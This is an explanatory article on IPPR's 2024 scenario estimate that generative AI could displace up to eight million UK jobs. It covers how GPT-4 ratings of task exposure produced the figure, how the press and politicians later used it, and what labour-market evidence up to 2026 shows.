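# IPPR's estimate that AI could displace eight million UK jobs: reporting, criticism and political use

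## What did IPPR estimate, and how did it reach eight million?

In March 2024 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left British think tank, published a report on how UK jobs could be affected by generative AI, which is software that produces text, code and other content. Carsten Jung, a senior economist at IPPR, and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan, a senior research fellow there, wrote the report. *Transformed by AI* (Jung and Desikan, 2024) calculates what would happen under several sets of assumptions, but does not estimate how likely those assumptions are. In the most extreme scenario, 7.9 million jobs disappear and the economy does not grow. IPPR rounded that number up in the headline of its press release, *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* (2024), and the report became best known for the rounded figure.

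Jung and Desikan reached the estimate of eight million jobs in two steps. They first measured how much of the UK's work AI could speed up, then made assumptions about what employers would do with the time saved.

### Measuring exposure

Jung and Desikan took tasks from O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation, and linked them to the occupations in the UK Labour Force Survey, a large household survey. To do this they used a crosswalk, a table that pairs American occupations with British ones. This gave them about 22,000 tasks. The calculation therefore assumes that British workers, such as personal assistants, do the same tasks as Americans in the matching occupation.

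IPPR gave every task to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, along with the name of the occupation. It asked for a yes or no answer on whether a person using GPT-4 or something similar could do the task at least 50 per cent faster. An occupation's exposure is the share of yes answers, with some weighting. Weighting the answers by hours worked gives a figure for the whole economy.

A task counts as exposed here if AI could speed it up, even if a person still does it with AI's help. The authors note that a test of full automation would have produced a much lower figure.

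They ran the exercise for two kinds of AI:

- "Here and now" AI is generative AI as it existed in early 2024, such as GPT-4 used by itself. It gave an exposure of 11 per cent.
- "Integrated" AI is the same kind of model connected to company data and software and able to carry out actions, such as placing an order or making a booking. It gave 59 per cent.

The increase from 11 to 59 per cent therefore depends on connecting the model to other tools and data and does not require a more capable model. For the integrated case, IPPR wrote a longer prompt describing a system at GPT-4's level that could use the internet, run code, store data, analyse images and video, and work with other programs. The prompt also listed grounds for answering no: the task involves exercising authority, usually requires a good deal of empathy, carries high stakes, or would first need significant re-engineering, such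 as installing cameras or starting to record information.

For example, IPPR counted analysing sales trends, a task for marketing directors, as exposed to both kinds of AI. It counted preparing reports on pupils, a task for secondary school teachers, as exposed only to integrated AI, which could draw on the school's records. It counted moderating a university seminar and fitting a window frame as exposed to neither.

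The estimates for each type of work follow from choices like these. The share of tasks exposed rises from 19 per cent with "here and now" AI to 70 per cent with "integrated" AI for repetitive cognitive work, from 13 to 78 per cent for organisational and strategic work, from 5 to 40 per cent for interpersonal work, and from zero to 10 per cent for manual work. Personal assistants and other secretaries are the occupation most exposed to here and now AI, with 69 per cent of their tasks exposed.

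### Where the test came from, and how the authors checked it

The approach comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a study of the US labour market by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. They called a task exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. About 15 per cent of US tasks met this test with a language model alone, and between 47 and 56 per cent met it with added software. IPPR's two figures are broadly similar.

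Eloundou and colleagues, however, used human raters as well as GPT-4 and took the human ratings as their main results, whereas IPPR's figures rest on GPT-4's answers. The wording of the threshold also changed, from halving the time a task takes to working 50 per cent faster, which still takes two-thirds of the time. Eloundou and colleagues estimated only exposure. They did not distinguish between AI that assists workers and AI that displaces them, or forecast how fast anyone would adopt it, so the conversion into lost jobs is IPPR's own. They also called the 50 per cent threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and guessed that real savings would be smaller than their estimates.

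Jung and Desikan scored a sample of tasks themselves to check GPT-4's answers. Their scores matched GPT-4's on 87 per cent of tasks for "here and now" AI and on 76 per cent for "integrated" AI.

The 87 per cent agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If only about one task in nine gets a yes, a rater who answered no every time would match the model on nearly 90 per cent of tasks. Eloundou and colleagues found the same effect when they measured exposure to a language model alone. Humans and GPT-4 agreed 81 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. The 76 per cent agreement is more informative because yes and no answers are more evenly balanced there. It means the authors would have answered differently from the model on about a quarter of the tasks they checked. The 76 per cent also applies to the kind of AI behind the eight million estimate.

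In an appendix they also report a high correlation, 0.8, between their own scores and the model's on a sample of 250 tasks. This cannot describe the same yes-or-no answers as the 76 per cent, because with 76 per cent agreement the correlation could be at most about 0.6. They do not explain how the two checks relate. Disagreements tended to fall on borderline work such as research, analysis and monitoring. All of these checks compare GPT-4's answers with the judgements of two people who had tuned its instructions to their own principles, not with measurements of how long the tasks take.

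### Turning exposure into scenarios

Jung and Desikan then asked what would happen if AI were used everywhere it could be. The answer depends on whether employers use AI to help the same workers produce more or better output (augmentation) or to produce the same output with fewer workers (displacement). Jung and Desikan calculated three scenarios for each kind of AI.

| Scenario | "Here and now" AI: jobs lost | "Here and now" AI: gain in output | "Integrated" AI: jobs lost | "Integrated" AI: gain in output |
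|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full augmentation | 0 | £92bn (4% of GDP) | 0 | £305bn (13.4% of GDP) |
| Central | 545,000 | £64bn (3.1% of GDP) | 4.4 million | £144bn (6.3% of GDP) |
| Full displacement | 1.5 million | 0 | 7.9 million | 0 |

In the full-augmentation scenario, everyone keeps their job and produces more. A copywriter, for example, writes more copy, and somebody buys it. IPPR concedes that demand for the extra copy may be limited.

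In the full-displacement scenario, demand does not grow, employers turn the whole saving into job cuts, and the people they let go find no new work.

In its central scenario, IPPR assumes displacement in jobs where AI could speed up more than 40 per cent of tasks, meaning that fewer people produce the same output. Where the share is below 40 per cent, it assumes that everyone stays and output rises. IPPR gives no evidence for setting the threshold at 40 per cent.

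IPPR bases its GDP figures on wages. It assumes that each task contributes proportionally to a job's value, and it uses the job's pay to measure that value. One entry, which gives £64bn as 3.1 per cent of GDP, looks like a mistake. The other rows imply a GDP of roughly £2.3 trillion, which would make £64bn 2.8 per cent.

### Rebuilding the 7.9 million

Jung and Desikan do not show how they got from 59 per cent exposure to 7.9 million jobs, so the calculation below is this reference report's own reconstruction.

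A note to their table of scenarios supplies the key assumption, which is that workers do the exposed tasks exactly 50 per cent faster. Suppose that this means half the time. If output stays fixed, employers then need half as many hours for the exposed part of the work, and with about 27 million workers the sums come out as follows:

- Integrated AI: 59% × 50% × 27 million = 8.0 million jobs
- "Here and now" AI: 11% × 50% × 27 million = 1.5 million jobs

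Both results are within 0.1 million of the published ones. The 27 million was chosen to fit, so the match alone proves little. The ratio between the two scenarios is better evidence because it does not depend on the number of workers or the time saved. Exposure to integrated AI is 5.4 times exposure to here and now AI, and the job losses differ by a factor of 5.3, as one would expect if IPPR calculated job losses in proportion to exposure.

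The figure of 27 million workers is lower than the official counts for 2023. UK Housing Review's *Measures of employment and unemployment in the UK*, which compiles official statistics, puts the number of employees at 28.7 million in the second quarter of that year, based on the Labour Force Survey. The *Labour market overview, UK* (2023) from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives 30.0 million employees on payrolls in June. Including the self-employed and a few smaller groups, ONS counted 33.0 million people in employment in the first quarter of 2023, the quarter whose survey data IPPR used.

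At least two things could explain the gap, and nothing in the report shows which is right. Some workers may have dropped out of the data when IPPR matched British occupations to American ones. Or IPPR may have counted full-time equivalents instead of individual workers. The ONS put total hours worked in that quarter at 1,052 million a week, equivalent to about 27 million people working 39 hours each.

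Other inputs fit less well:

| Number of workers | Time saved on exposed tasks | Jobs lost, "integrated" AI | Jobs lost, "here and now" AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 million (fitted) | Half | 8.0 million | 1.5 million |
| 28.7 million (employees) | Half | 8.5 million | 1.6 million |
| 33 million (all in employment) | Half | 9.7 million | 1.8 million |
| 33 million (all in employment) | One third | 6.5 million | 1.2 million |
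| IPPR's published figures | | 7.9 million | 1.5 million |

The row with one third is based on the literal meaning of "50 per cent faster". On that reading, and with everyone in employment included, the headline figure would have been six and a half million. The choice of reading therefore changes the result by more than a million jobs.

The reconstruction does not work for the central scenario. Jung and Desikan write that two-thirds of jobs are highly exposed to integrated AI, and elsewhere they set the threshold for high exposure at 40 per cent. Even if the remaining third of jobs all sat right at that threshold, they would account for about 13 of the 59 percentage points of exposure, leaving 46 for the jobs above it. Half of 46 per cent of 27 million is 6.2 million, compared with the published 4.4 million. Some further assumption must lower the central figure, but Jung and Desikan do not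 state it.

In the full-displacement scenario, the 7.9 million is most likely saved labour time converted into jobs. If ten office workers each spend 60 per cent of the week on exposed tasks, and AI halves the time those tasks take, each has 30 per cent of the week free and seven people could do the work of ten. All ten jobs are exposed, but three disappear, and the eight million corresponds to those three. The two-thirds figure is the one for highly exposed jobs, and would be some 22 million of the 33 million people in employment.

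### The authors' own caveats

Jung and Desikan write that their scenarios are "not predictions" but tools for thinking through what could plausibly happen. They call the full-displacement scenario "extreme, merely for illustrative purposes" and add that displaced people could move to other jobs. They do not expect an immediate "job apocalypse".

IPPR modelled displaced workers moving to other jobs, but only for the central scenario. It matched them to less exposed jobs with similar tasks and seniority, and found that some elementary administration occupations would have to absorb newcomers equal to more than 75 per cent of their existing workforce. That calculation assumes demand for the receiving jobs stays constant, so it too is somewhat pessimistic.

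All the scenarios, including the optimistic ones, assume that employers use generative AI wherever it can be used. IPPR accepts that actual adoption could vary widely between large and small firms, and that deeper integration "is not a given". It also thought that AI might transform knowledge work within a few years, but it did not date any of the scenarios, so the 7.9 million estimate cannot be checked against a particular year.

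## How was the figure reported, and how have politicians used it?

IPPR's press release gave the full-displacement scenario more prominence than Jung and Desikan's report had. Some journalists then left out that it was a worst case, or added a date that Jung and Desikan had not set. Politicians have used the number much less, and most of its later appearances in political debate come from IPPR itself.

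### The press release

IPPR titled its press release of 27 March 2024 "Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI unless government acts". Below the headline, it set out all three scenarios for both kinds of AI, labelled "worst case", "central" and "best case", and gave the output gains alongside the job losses.

The report has a different emphasis. Jung and Desikan begin their summary with the economic history of new technology and the claim that generative AI will transform knowledge work. They mention the eight million only on the summary's third page, after the scenario in which nobody loses a job. Some of the wording also changed between the two documents:

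| Subject | In the report | In the press release |
|---|---|---|
| The most extreme scenario | "extreme, merely for illustrative purposes" | "a real possibility" without government action and with companies "left to their own devices" |
| A "job apocalypse" | The authors do not expect an immediate one | "not inevitable" |
| Deeper use of AI by firms | "not a given" | A second wave in which companies "will integrate" AI more deeply |
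| The 59 per cent | Tasks a person could do at least 50 per cent faster with AI's help | "AI doing 59 per cent of tasks" |

The change from not expecting a "job apocalypse" to calling it "not inevitable" is easy to miss. People who do not expect one think it unlikely, at least for now, while those who call it "not inevitable" may still think it the most likely outcome. IPPR did keep some qualifications. It called the scenarios "illustrative", stated in a bullet point near the top that the 59 per cent depends on whether companies integrate AI more deeply, and explained the test of speed in the notes to editors.

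The phrase "unless government acts" had the most effect on later coverage. Jung and Desikan argued in the report that only policy could bring about the better scenarios. But their scenarios differ in assumptions about demand and employers' decisions, and government policy is not an input, so the 7.9 million figure does not estimate what would happen under current policy. Nor did they calculate how many of those jobs their proposals would save. The closest figure they give is up to 725,000 new green jobs by 2030, from the Committee on Climate Change, the government's climate adviser, and they say this might not be enough.

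IPPR's worst-case figure of 7.9 million job losses is most likely saved working time converted into jobs. But IPPR also wrote that AI replaces "all jobs at risk" in this scenario, which makes the figure sound like a count of vulnerable jobs.

### In the news

The Press Association, a news agency that supplies British papers, followed the press release closely. Its story, *Up to eight million UK jobs at risk from AI, report says* (Landi, 2024), which the Independent carried, used the words "worst case scenario" in the first sentence. Landi also gave the best case but left out the central one. She added a condition, writing that 59 per cent of tasks could be vulnerable to replacement "if no intervention occurs". Jung and Desikan did not calculate a different percentage for a government that intervenes.

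Anghel's *AI ‘apocalypse’ could wipe out 8 million jobs in the U.K.* (2024), a Bloomberg story that Fortune carried, presented IPPR's figure without the scenario label. Anghel wrote that as many as eight million workers are at risk "with current government policy", and credited IPPR with an estimate that AI "will wipe out 8 million jobs" and bring no growth unless policy changes. This turns a scenario into a forecast that depends on policy staying the same, a condition IPPR never modelled. Anghel did keep the words "best-case scenario" for the outcome with no job losses.

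Other outlets repeated Bloomberg's version. Its opening paragraphs appear almost unchanged in *UK stands to lose eight million jobs from AI, analysis warns*, in Malaysia's The Star, and in *8 million UK workers stand to lose roles in AI ‘jobs apocalypse’*, in Ireland's Business Post. A subheading in the Business Post article also misstates 60 per cent of tasks as "up to 60 per cent of jobs". Robson (2024) used nearly the same "will wipe out" sentence, also without the words "worst case", in *AI ‘job apocalypse’ could displace eight million UK jobs, warns study*, for the business technology site Verdict.

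The London business paper City AM led with the economic gains. Its story, *AI could add £144bn to GDP over next five years*, gives the central scenario's GDP gain in the headline and both extremes in the first sentence. It is the only one of these stories to rank the scenarios by likelihood, describing the loss of 4.4 million jobs as "more likely, according to IPPR". Jung and Desikan say they focus mostly on the central scenario, but they do not call it more likely than the others. City AM also wrote that 59 per cent of jobs were at risk, which would be about 19 million, but a few lines later put the number at 7.9 million. The five-year period in the headline probably comes from Jung, who said in the release that AI could transform knowledge work "over the next five years". Jung did not apply that period to the GDP figures.

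*AI Poses ‘Jobs Apocalypse’, Warns Report*, Silicon UK's retelling of the Guardian's story, gives a shorter period. The trade site credits the Guardian with the warning that almost eight million jobs could go in a "jobs apocalypse". It keeps the label "worst-case scenario" but places the job losses and the absence of growth within three to five years. Tech Monitor, another trade publication, also wrote of "the next three to five years", but as the time in which the country must choose its course. The phrase appears once in IPPR's report, in a Goldman Sachs finding that 65 per cent of chief executives expected AI to affect their business within that time, and is unrelated to the report's scenarios. Reporters may have taken it from that passage, or IPPR may have given it to them directly.

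Silicon UK also mixed up the two kinds of AI. It compared the worst case for integrated AI, 7.9 million lost jobs, with the best case for "here and now" AI, a gain of £92bn or 4 per cent of GDP. The best case for integrated AI is a gain of £305bn, more than three times as large.

Two publications that campaign on poverty and work reported the figure differently. Big Issue's *'Job apocalypse'* had the most alarming headline phrase and compared the losses to every full-time worker in the National Health Service losing their job five times over, but it also gave all three scenarios in full. The Morning Star, a left-wing daily, opened by reporting that up to eight million jobs were at risk if the government failed to adopt an industrial strategy for AI, and gave no job figure for either of the other scenarios.

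| Story | Led with | Kept "worst case"? | Gave the central scenario? | Date or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landi, Press Association | Eight million jobs | Yes | No | "If no intervention occurs", for the 59 per cent |
| Anghel, Bloomberg | Eight million jobs | No | No | "With current government policy" |
| Robson, Verdict | Eight million jobs | No | No | "With current government policy" |
| City AM | £144bn a year | Yes | Yes, as "more likely" | Five years, for the gains |
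| Silicon UK, after the Guardian | Almost eight million jobs | Yes | No | Three to five years |
| Big Issue | Eight million jobs | Yes | Yes | Government intervention, as in the release |
| Morning Star | Eight million jobs | Only when discussing GDP | No | If there is no industrial strategy |

Five of these seven stories omit the central scenario and so leave readers with one extreme or both. The writers appear to have worked from IPPR's release. All five stories that give the best-case gain use the release's figure of £306bn a year, while Jung and Desikan put it at £305bn.

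The most distorted account came from the specialist site AI News (2024), which reported that the study "warns of an imminent 'job apocalypse'" threatening "over eight million careers". Both "imminent" and "over" contradict the report.

Jung also appeared on the BBC to discuss a new report on AI and UK jobs. IPPR's notice of the appearance, *Carsten Jung on BBC discussing AI*, is undated and does not mention the eight million figure.

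### The first responses

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then under a Conservative government, called the research "hugely speculative". A spokesperson told the Press Association that "numerous reports" predicted AI would create a great many jobs, but named none of them. According to Landi, the spokesperson added that AI already contributed more than £3.7bn a year to the economy and that the government had invested £290m in skills since 2018.

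"Speculative" is a fair word for the eight million figure, which Jung and Desikan decline to call a prediction. The point about new jobs also applies directly to the full-displacement scenario, in which they assume that displaced people find no work. But the department did not challenge the exposure scores or the assumed time savings, and it offered no estimate of its own.

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, took the report as support for an existing campaign, for which it had set up a taskforce in September 2023 to draft an AI and employment bill. Kate Bell, its assistant general secretary, told the Morning Star that the risk of job losses was real "but it doesn't have to be this way". Bell asked for a strong say for workers through consultation and collective bargaining, investment in retraining, and employment law that protects people from exploitation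 and discrimination. Much of what she asked for concerns how employers use AI on the staff they keep, so the case for those measures does not depend on whether eight million or one million people might lose their jobs.

Jaeger Glucina, managing director of Luminance, a company that sells AI for legal work, was more optimistic, telling Robson that businesses should see AI as an opportunity rather than something to fear.

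### IPPR's later use of the number

IPPR returned to the figure on 13 January 2025, when the new Labour government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for spreading AI through the economy. In IPPR's *Government's AI Action Plan is a first step* (2025), Jung, by then its head of AI, said earlier research had "found" that AI could lead either to eight million job losses and no growth, or to no job losses and gains of up to £306bn a year. Like much of the press, Jung left out the central scenario. Jung welcomed the plan, saying ministers now understood the need to steer AI towards the better outcome.

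The Independent repeated the eight million figure in early 2025, in a story about a later IPPR report, and still described it as the "worst-case scenario".

IPPR had changed its wording by 29 May 2026. In a release calling for stronger workers' rights, IPPR (2026) wrote that it "estimates that up to eight million UK jobs could eventually be displaced" by AI. It kept "up to" and "could", but no longer mentioned a scenario, a worst case or the assumption that demand stays flat, and it gave no figures for the other two cases. It also said that AI could assist workers if employers consult them. Adding "eventually" is reasonable because the estimate never had a date, but it makes the claim harder to test.

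This time IPPR used the number to support specific demands: a legal duty on employers to disclose their use of AI and consult on it, a levy to pay for retraining, and "portable benefits" that give workers tailored support for costs such as training and legal help. It also cited a newer survey in which one worker in 25 said they had already lost a job because of AI. The release quoted Paul Nowak, the TUC's general secretary, but he did not mention the eight million figure.

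IPPR does not always cite the figure. Six weeks earlier, in a release about sharing the gains from AI, IPPR (2026) had warned of "significant labour market disruption expected in the next twelve months" but did not say how many jobs could be affected.

IPPR's researchers have been more careful when speaking at greater length. In late 2025 Jung spoke to The House, a magazine about Parliament, for Vickers's *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?*. Jung said AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, were "only in [their] infancy" when IPPR wrote the report. Jung expected agents to make it easier to move to the phase of integrated AI, so the timeline was "maybe a bit more near-term" than Jung had thought. Jung added that the report had probably identified the right occupations.

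This revises when firms might adopt integrated AI but leaves open how many jobs would go once they had. Because the authors had published no dates, readers cannot tell how far the timeline moved. Jung also described a future in which, without government help, things "might eventually be OK" after a transition that could be "quite brutal for some people", whereas in the full-displacement scenario behind the eight million, people who lose their jobs never find others. Vickers reported IPPR's 11 and 59 per cent but not the eight million, and took job-loss figures from the Tony Blair Institute, another think tank.

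Roa Powell, a senior research fellow at IPPR, wrote *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View* for the same magazine in 2026. Powell says that IPPR "imagines scenarios" that range from a loss of eight million jobs to no losses, a description closer to the original report than the May 2026 release was. Powell uses the range as an example of how widely forecasts differ, which ministers could use as an excuse for doing nothing. Powell's argument rests on other evidence, such as the job cuts that BT, IBM and other firms have attributed to AI. Powell accepts that capable AI does not automatically displace anyone, because adoption also depends on law, cost and what customers prefer. But Powell argues that the government should plan now for ways to tax the profits, because by the time there is firm data it may be too late to prepare.

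### In Parliament

Examples of named politicians using the figure are hard to find outside IPPR. Somebody may have cited it in a speech or a leaflet, but no MP, peer or minister has regularly used it to argue their case. Several public exchanges on AI and jobs did not mention it.

Ministers have tended to talk about the gains from AI. In the House of Lords on 13 November 2025, Baroness Sherlock, a Labour minister, answered a question about AI and employment by citing a World Economic Forum forecast of 170 million new jobs. She said the biggest risk to the country was "in not embracing artificial intelligence" (Parallel Parliament, *Jobs Market*, 2025). Around the same time, the employment minister, Diana Johnson, told an MP in a written answer that the Department for Work and Pensions had made no current assessment of AI's potential impact on employment, according to Vickers. A Whitehall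 source told the magazine that officials had commissioned several pieces of research, none of them for publication. The government published an assessment in January 2026 that cited the IMF and the OECD but not IPPR.

Backbenchers who worry about job losses have not relied on IPPR's figure either. Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town, a Labour peer, asked the government on 25 February 2026 to speed up research into threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market. His question, in Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2026), contains no estimate of how many jobs could be lost.

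Neil Duncan-Jordan, the Labour MP for Poole, devoted much of a Commons speech on 8 July 2026 to AI and work but did not mention the eight million figure, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief. Beyond the Vote's *Societal Impact of AI* identifies Duncan-Jordan as the opening speaker in the debate, which was on AI and society. Duncan-Jordan said that many entry-level jobs had already disappeared, proposed a levy on companies that replace large numbers of workers with AI, and backed the TUC's call for a duty to disclose the use of AI and a right for workers to negotiate over it. These proposals resemble the ones IPPR had published six weeks before. The speech used statistics about opinion instead: seven in ten workers worry about what AI will do to their jobs, and only 7 per cent of the public expect society to share the gains fairly.

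On the same day, the Commons Business and Trade Committee held the last hearing of its inquiry into AI and the workforce, which it published as *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, began by asking the economist Carl-Benedikt Frey for his best assumptions about the effect on the UK labour market. Frey gave no total, but said he saw little impact so far beyond pockets such as translation and coding, and expected both automation and augmentation to follow. Baroness Lane-Fox, a former president of the British Chambers of Commerce, doubted anyone who claimed a clear view of the next three to five years. Another witness, Adam Cantwell-Corn, said 500 call-centre workers at British Gas were about to lose their jobs, partly because customers were using chatbots.

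## Can exposure to AI show how many jobs will be lost?

Exposure scores roughly indicate which jobs AI could change, but not how many will be lost. Job losses also depend on how much time AI saves, how many firms use it, and whether customers buy more when output gets cheaper. Studies of actual employment up to mid-2026 find fewer young people working in some exposed occupations, but no general loss of jobs.

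### Direct replies to IPPR

Few critics have answered IPPR by name. Apart from the government's "hugely speculative" remark, the clearest reply was *If people lose their jobs to AI they'll do.....something else*, from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute took the 7.9 million figure as given and disputed the idea that the economy would not grow. It argued that human wants are unlimited, so people who lose one kind of work can meet other wants. Its main example was farming, which once occupied 90 per cent of people and now needs about 2 per cent.

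This is a fair challenge to the assumption that displaced workers find no new jobs. But Jung and Desikan had themselves called that scenario extreme, and the institute quoted a news story about their report without including their caveats. The institute also accepted that transitions can be difficult, but did not estimate how long one might last.

Replies to IPPR's estimate from the Institute of Economic Affairs, another free-market think tank, or from academic labour economists are hard to find. Most of the relevant criticism concerns exposure estimates in general. For example, *Britain isn't post-work* (Bell and Slaughter, 2024), written for the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, responded to a BBC headline about the IMF two months before IPPR published. Jung and Desikan discuss Bell's argument and agree that AI had not yet had a significant effect on employment.

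### A yes or no from GPT-4 is weak evidence of time saved

IPPR did not time anyone at work, but the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, has since done so. Its *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot with 500 people recruited online. Researchers gave them tasks based on four activities common to many occupations, and chose at random who could use a leading language model from early 2025.

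| Activity | Quality of work | Time taken | Points scored per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | 22% higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Drafting and specifying equipment | 23% higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Organising and planning work | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Interpreting information for others | No clear change | 42% less | 102% higher |
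| Average of all four | 25% higher | No clear change | 61% higher |

Interpreting information was the only activity in which AI saved at least a third of the time, as IPPR's test requires, and that saving was still less than the half on which the 7.9 million figure seems to be based. In two of the other activities, AI improved the work without speeding it up. That gives an employer no hours to cut, unless staff can stop earlier and accept the old quality.

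The pilot was small, and the researchers call its results preliminary. People used a model after a short tutorial, which is closer to "here and now" AI than to integrated AI. The results cast doubt on how easily GPT-4 could judge time savings, but they do not refute the 59 per cent figure.

Some experiments have found time savings as large as IPPR's test requires. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) lists speed gains of 59 per cent for writing and 56 per cent for software development. The other four gains it lists, including those for legal work and consulting, range from 20 to 44 per cent. Jung and Desikan themselves cite a consulting experiment in which people with GPT-4 finished tasks 25 per cent faster, half the speed-up their test requires.

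Time savings look smaller still across a whole working week. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found an average saving of 3 per cent across 11 AI-exposed occupations in Denmark. IPPR's assumptions for "here and now" AI imply a saving of about 5.5 per cent across the economy, and about 35 per cent for personal assistants and secretaries.

### Exposure is not adoption

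In all its scenarios, IPPR assumes that employers use AI wherever they can. Bell and Slaughter object that take-up also depends on cost, culture and regulation, which exposure scores don't measure.

Only about one firm in five used AI or planned to, according to official figures from July 2025 that the UK government cites. The rate was 36 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees and 14 per cent among those with five to nine. In firms that had adopted AI, fewer than a third of employees used it.

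Surveys of employers differ on how much AI has reduced jobs. Left Foot Forward, a left-wing news site, cites a British Chambers of Commerce survey in which 5 per cent of firms said they had cut staff because of AI. In a Morgan Stanley survey, British companies reported that AI had caused net job losses of 8 per cent in a year, twice the international average, according to Carrier Management (2026). But Morgan Stanley surveyed only firms that had used AI for at least a year, in five industries it considered exposed, so the 8 per cent figure cannot be applied to the whole economy. Both surveys also rely on employers' own explanations for job cuts.

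Jung and Desikan reply that adoption will be faster than in the past. Steam engines took about 120 years to spread and electricity about 60, they write, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. They also point out that much knowledge work is already digital, so firms need less new investment. The comparison slightly favours their argument, since opening a ChatGPT account is much easier than rebuilding a company's processes around AI, which the integrated scenario requires. Still, slow adoption would delay that scenario without ruling it out.

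### Cheaper output can create work

Suppose a freelance researcher sells ten studies a year at $10,000 each. AI halves the time each study takes, and competition then halves the price. If customers buy more than twice as many studies as before, researchers have more work. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, gave this example in an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*.

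The elasticity of demand measures how strongly sales respond to price. An elasticity of zero means customers buy no more when the price falls, and an elasticity of one means total spending stays the same.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of ten office workers, where AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of output by 30 per cent. If the price falls by the same 30 per cent and the elasticity is a constant *e*, the number of workers needed is 10 × 0.7^(1 − *e*):

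| Elasticity of demand | Workers needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 12 |

IPPR's full-displacement scenario puts every job in the economy in the top row. That is very unlikely to be right, but nobody knows which rows the jobs belong in. Klein Teeselink told Singh that economists know little about which jobs have elastic demand. Demand was elastic in the car industry. Assembly lines cut the labour needed for each car, but the industry employed more workers because many more people could afford a car.

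New kinds of work can also appear. Jung and Desikan cite a finding by the American labour economist David Autor and colleagues that about 60 per cent of US jobs today did not exist in 1940. Bell and Slaughter add that earlier warnings of job losses proved wrong. About a decade before they wrote, a widely reported study estimated that 35 per cent of British jobs were at risk from computers, but employment then rose to a series of record highs.

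Jung and Desikan give three reasons not to take much comfort from this history:

- Earlier waves of automation took decades. Children went into different jobs from their parents, and fewer people had to change occupation in the middle of their careers.
- Some groups lost work for a very long time. When textile production moved from homes to factories in the late 18th century, women lost much of their paid work, and their share of employment did not regain its earlier peak until the 1980s.
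- People cannot easily move into jobs that need different skills, especially when they have to do it quickly.

The textile example is the strongest of the three. The Adam Smith Institute uses the same industry to argue the opposite, praising the spinning jenny for freeing women from hours of hand-spinning. Both arguments can be right, since the country became richer while many women lost their earnings. But that growth means the example does not support a scenario in which millions lose their jobs and output stays flat.

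The argument about speed depends on rapid change, which had not shown up in overall employment by mid-2026. Retraining is a more immediate problem. Jung told Vickers that people who leave a job to retrain lose all their income. Vickers reports that UK unemployment benefit is the third lowest in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

### The scores date from 2024

Jung and Desikan asked GPT-4 to judge systems no more capable than itself. AI has improved a great deal since. The UK government reports that the length of the coding, cybersecurity and research tasks that AI agents can complete has doubled roughly every seven months. It also cites a test of more than 1,300 tasks from professionals' work, in which the best model matched or beat human experts nearly half the time. In 2026, Powell put the figure at 71 per cent for tasks that take a person a full day.

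These results make it hard to argue that AI can't do the tasks IPPR counted. IPPR's worst case of 7.9 million lost jobs may now be too low, because it assumes people still spend half as long on the exposed tasks as before. If agents did those tasks with no human time, the same calculation would give about 16 million lost jobs (59 per cent of 27 million).

Even if AI agents improve, firms may not use them, because cost, law and customers' preferences still matter. More capable AI could cut more jobs, but it also makes output cheaper, so demand could rise more too. There would be much less reason to expect new work for people if AI could also do most of the new jobs more cheaply, but exposure scores cover only today's tasks and cannot show whether that will happen.

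The ranking of occupations may be out of date too. Developers increasingly improve AI through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Klein Teeselink and Philip Moreira Tomei have built an index of the jobs that AI could learn this way. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence is changing...and so are assumptions about its impact on jobs*, the next wave of AI may affect very different workers from the writers, analysts and software developers in earlier studies.

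### What has happened to employment in the UK

Klein Teeselink compared British firms and occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, using millions of job adverts and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. The study measures exposure much as IPPR does, by the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do in about half the time. Before ChatGPT, the more and less exposed groups followed similar trends.

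Vickers reports that firms with highly exposed workforces cut employment by 4.5 per cent on average. Junior positions fell by 5.8 per cent, and the firms became 16.3 percentage points less likely to advertise new vacancies. According to the UK government, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure across occupations was associated with a 3.9 per cent fall in job adverts. The fall became statistically significant about seven months after ChatGPT's release and was confined to well-paid occupations. Adverts returned to their original level after about 20 months.

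These numbers cannot be scaled up to a national total, because people one firm does not hire may find work at another. Adverts also record what employers say they want, not the work people do inside firms, as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) points out. Klein Teeselink told Singh that the UK result might reflect firms holding back from hiring because they did not know whether they would need the staff in a few years. The later recovery in adverts would fit that explanation.

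*Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, Serôdio's newer analysis for the think tank British Progress, found the opposite in official UK survey data up to March 2026. Since ChatGPT's release, employment had grown 1.7 to 6.1 per cent faster in occupations near the top of the exposure ranking (the 90th percentile) than in those near the bottom (the 10th). Employment in the least exposed occupations was 2 to 4 per cent below its 2021 level, mostly because of losses in building, machine operation, warehousing and delivery.

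The exposed occupations were already growing faster before ChatGPT, so Serôdio does not credit AI with the growth. Klein Teeselink followed firms and their hiring, while Serôdio counted everyone in an occupation. Firms can hire far fewer juniors for a year or two without much effect on the total number of people in a profession.

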